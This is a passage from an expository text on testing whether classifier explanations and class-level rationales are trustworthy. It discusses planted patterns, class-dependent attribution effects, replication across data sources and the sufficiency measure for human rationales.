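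Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some of them knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. No explanation method led the others to reject the faulty classifier, and only one led those who knew to reject it. That method measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it can only confirm a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and compares explanations of networks that do and don't rely on one.

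To apply this to class-level rationales, one should run the complete procedure, including the averaging or clustering and the final cut-off. Suppose the procedure reports the tag for 18 of 20 networks that rely on it, and for 12 of 20 networks trained with the tag equally common in every class. A report of the tag is only 1.5 times as likely when the network relies on it as when it doesn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a network relied on the tag should raise that to 60% after such a report. Without the second group for comparison, 18 out of 20 would have looked excellent.

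The procedure may also work better for one class than for another. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated series of 150 random values and added a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position in each. Both classes had the same kind of pattern, but in class 1 it was either twice as strong or twice as long. They trained two types of network on eight such datasets and evaluated three explanation methods in two ways.

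The first measure was how well the highest scores matched the true position of the pattern. By this measure, the explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. The second measure was how much more the network's confidence fell when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring values than when they replaced the lowest-scoring ones. By this measure, the explanations were better for class 0 in six of the eight. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures was never higher than 0.29 and was sometimes negative.

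A class-level rationale might therefore look clear for one class and vague for another even when both contain the same kind of pattern, so it would be wise to plant the pattern in each class in turn. Researchers working with real data usually have only the second measure, which here often favoured the class whose patterns the explanations located less well.

Even when we know where a pattern is, we may not know which part of it a network uses. Baer and colleagues suspect that when the pattern was a sudden rise in level, the explanations highlighted the points where the level changed. The network could need only these points, but the explanation would still score low on the first measure because it missed the rest of the pattern. Planted patterns are also usually simpler than real ones, so a procedure that finds them may still miss real patterns. A procedure that fails to find even planted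 patterns should not be trusted to find unknown ones.

### Editing the pattern and changing the source

Adding a tag to an input and checking the prediction shows whether the classifier responds to the tag, but not whether the tag is part of what defines the class. That depends on whether the correct label should change too. For example, adding a hospital tag doesn't change the patient's age, so a network that changes its age prediction in response is relying on something that doesn't belong to the class.

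If editing the pattern changes both the prediction and the correct label, the pattern is probably part of the class and the classifier uses it. If only the correct label changes, the classifier is ignoring something essential. A reader can judge the new label of an edited review, but labeling an edited X-ray may need medical knowledge, since there is no real patient to examine. Edits also leave traces, such as a blank patch where a watermark used to be. The patch could affect the prediction by itself, so one should compare it with a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image.

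Repeating the count with examples from another hospital, website or period requires no editing. Suppose the word from the first test, which occurred in 12% of reviews in one class and 6% in the other, occurs in 9% and 8% of another 1,000 reviews from a different website, again 500 of each class. The second website shows no clear association (z is about 0.6), but that alone does not establish that the word is an artefact of the first. Testing whether the websites differ requires comparing the two differences, 6 points and 1 point. The gap between them is 5 points, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. A gap at least this large would occur by chance almost 5% of the time even if the association were equally strong on both websites, so the evidence that they differ is weak.

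If the association clearly persists in the new source, the third claim on the ladder has support, at least for these two sources. If it clearly disappears or reverses, the pattern is specific to the first source, which may be what an engineer wanted to know. The new source should differ from the first in the respect that raises suspicion. Posts from another year would test the "henry" association, and speeches from other states would test the association with national parks.

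### Comparing with human rationales

Rationales marked by people are often the easiest reference to find. If a classifier's rationales for "liked the look" mostly fall on phrases that annotators marked as about appearance, the classifier is probably attending to the right subject. But annotators mark what they consider relevant, partly from general knowledge, which can differ from what predicts the class in a dataset. Agreement with them therefore doesn't establish that a rationale reflects a regularity in the data, and a rationale can reflect one that no annotator would mark, such as a function word that happens to be typical of spoken texts.

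One can also ask whether the human rationales are enough for a classifier. The usual measure is called sufficiency:

sufficiency = (probability of the correct class given the full text) − (probability given the rationale alone)

The sufficiency score is 0 if a model does as well with the rationale alone as with the full text, and negative if it does better with the rationale. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether this score measures how informative a rationale is, using six datasets and four language models of similar size. If low scores indicate informative rationales, models should learn most from those with low scores.

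The results did not support this. Training the models to attend to the human rationales improved average performance in only six to eight of 14 task variants, depending on the model. The clearest success was BERT's detection of arguments about topics absent from its training data, where performance rose by 14%. The models were generally more accurate on texts with the highest sufficiency values, whose rationales should be the least informative, than on those with the lowest. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure reflects the influence of the surrounding text, and rename it contextual impact.

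Part of that result follows from the formula. A value close to 1 is possible only if the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on the full text, and a value close to −1 only if that probability is close to 0. The model must therefore be right more often on texts with values near 1 than on those near −1. The broader warning still holds, because the same value can result from a strong rationale in a helpful context or a weak one in a misleading context. Removing the context also leaves fragments unlike anything the model was trained on.

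The result also depends on which human annotations serve as the reference. Kamp and colleagues used a dataset of hateful and offensive posts in which several people had marked each text. They compared rationales containing every word that anyone had marked with rationales containing only the words that everyone had marked. The longer rationales did better on sufficiency with all four models, so the words that annotators disagreed about seem to have been useful.

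Human rationales are a much more reliable reference when the marked words make the label true. In one of the datasets, the task was to decide whether a sentence contains a person's name, and the rationale was the name, so a class-level rationale without names would miss what defines the class. For a label such as "offensive", people disagree about which words justify it, so a mismatch between the human and class-level rationales could be due to the annotators as easily as to the classifier.
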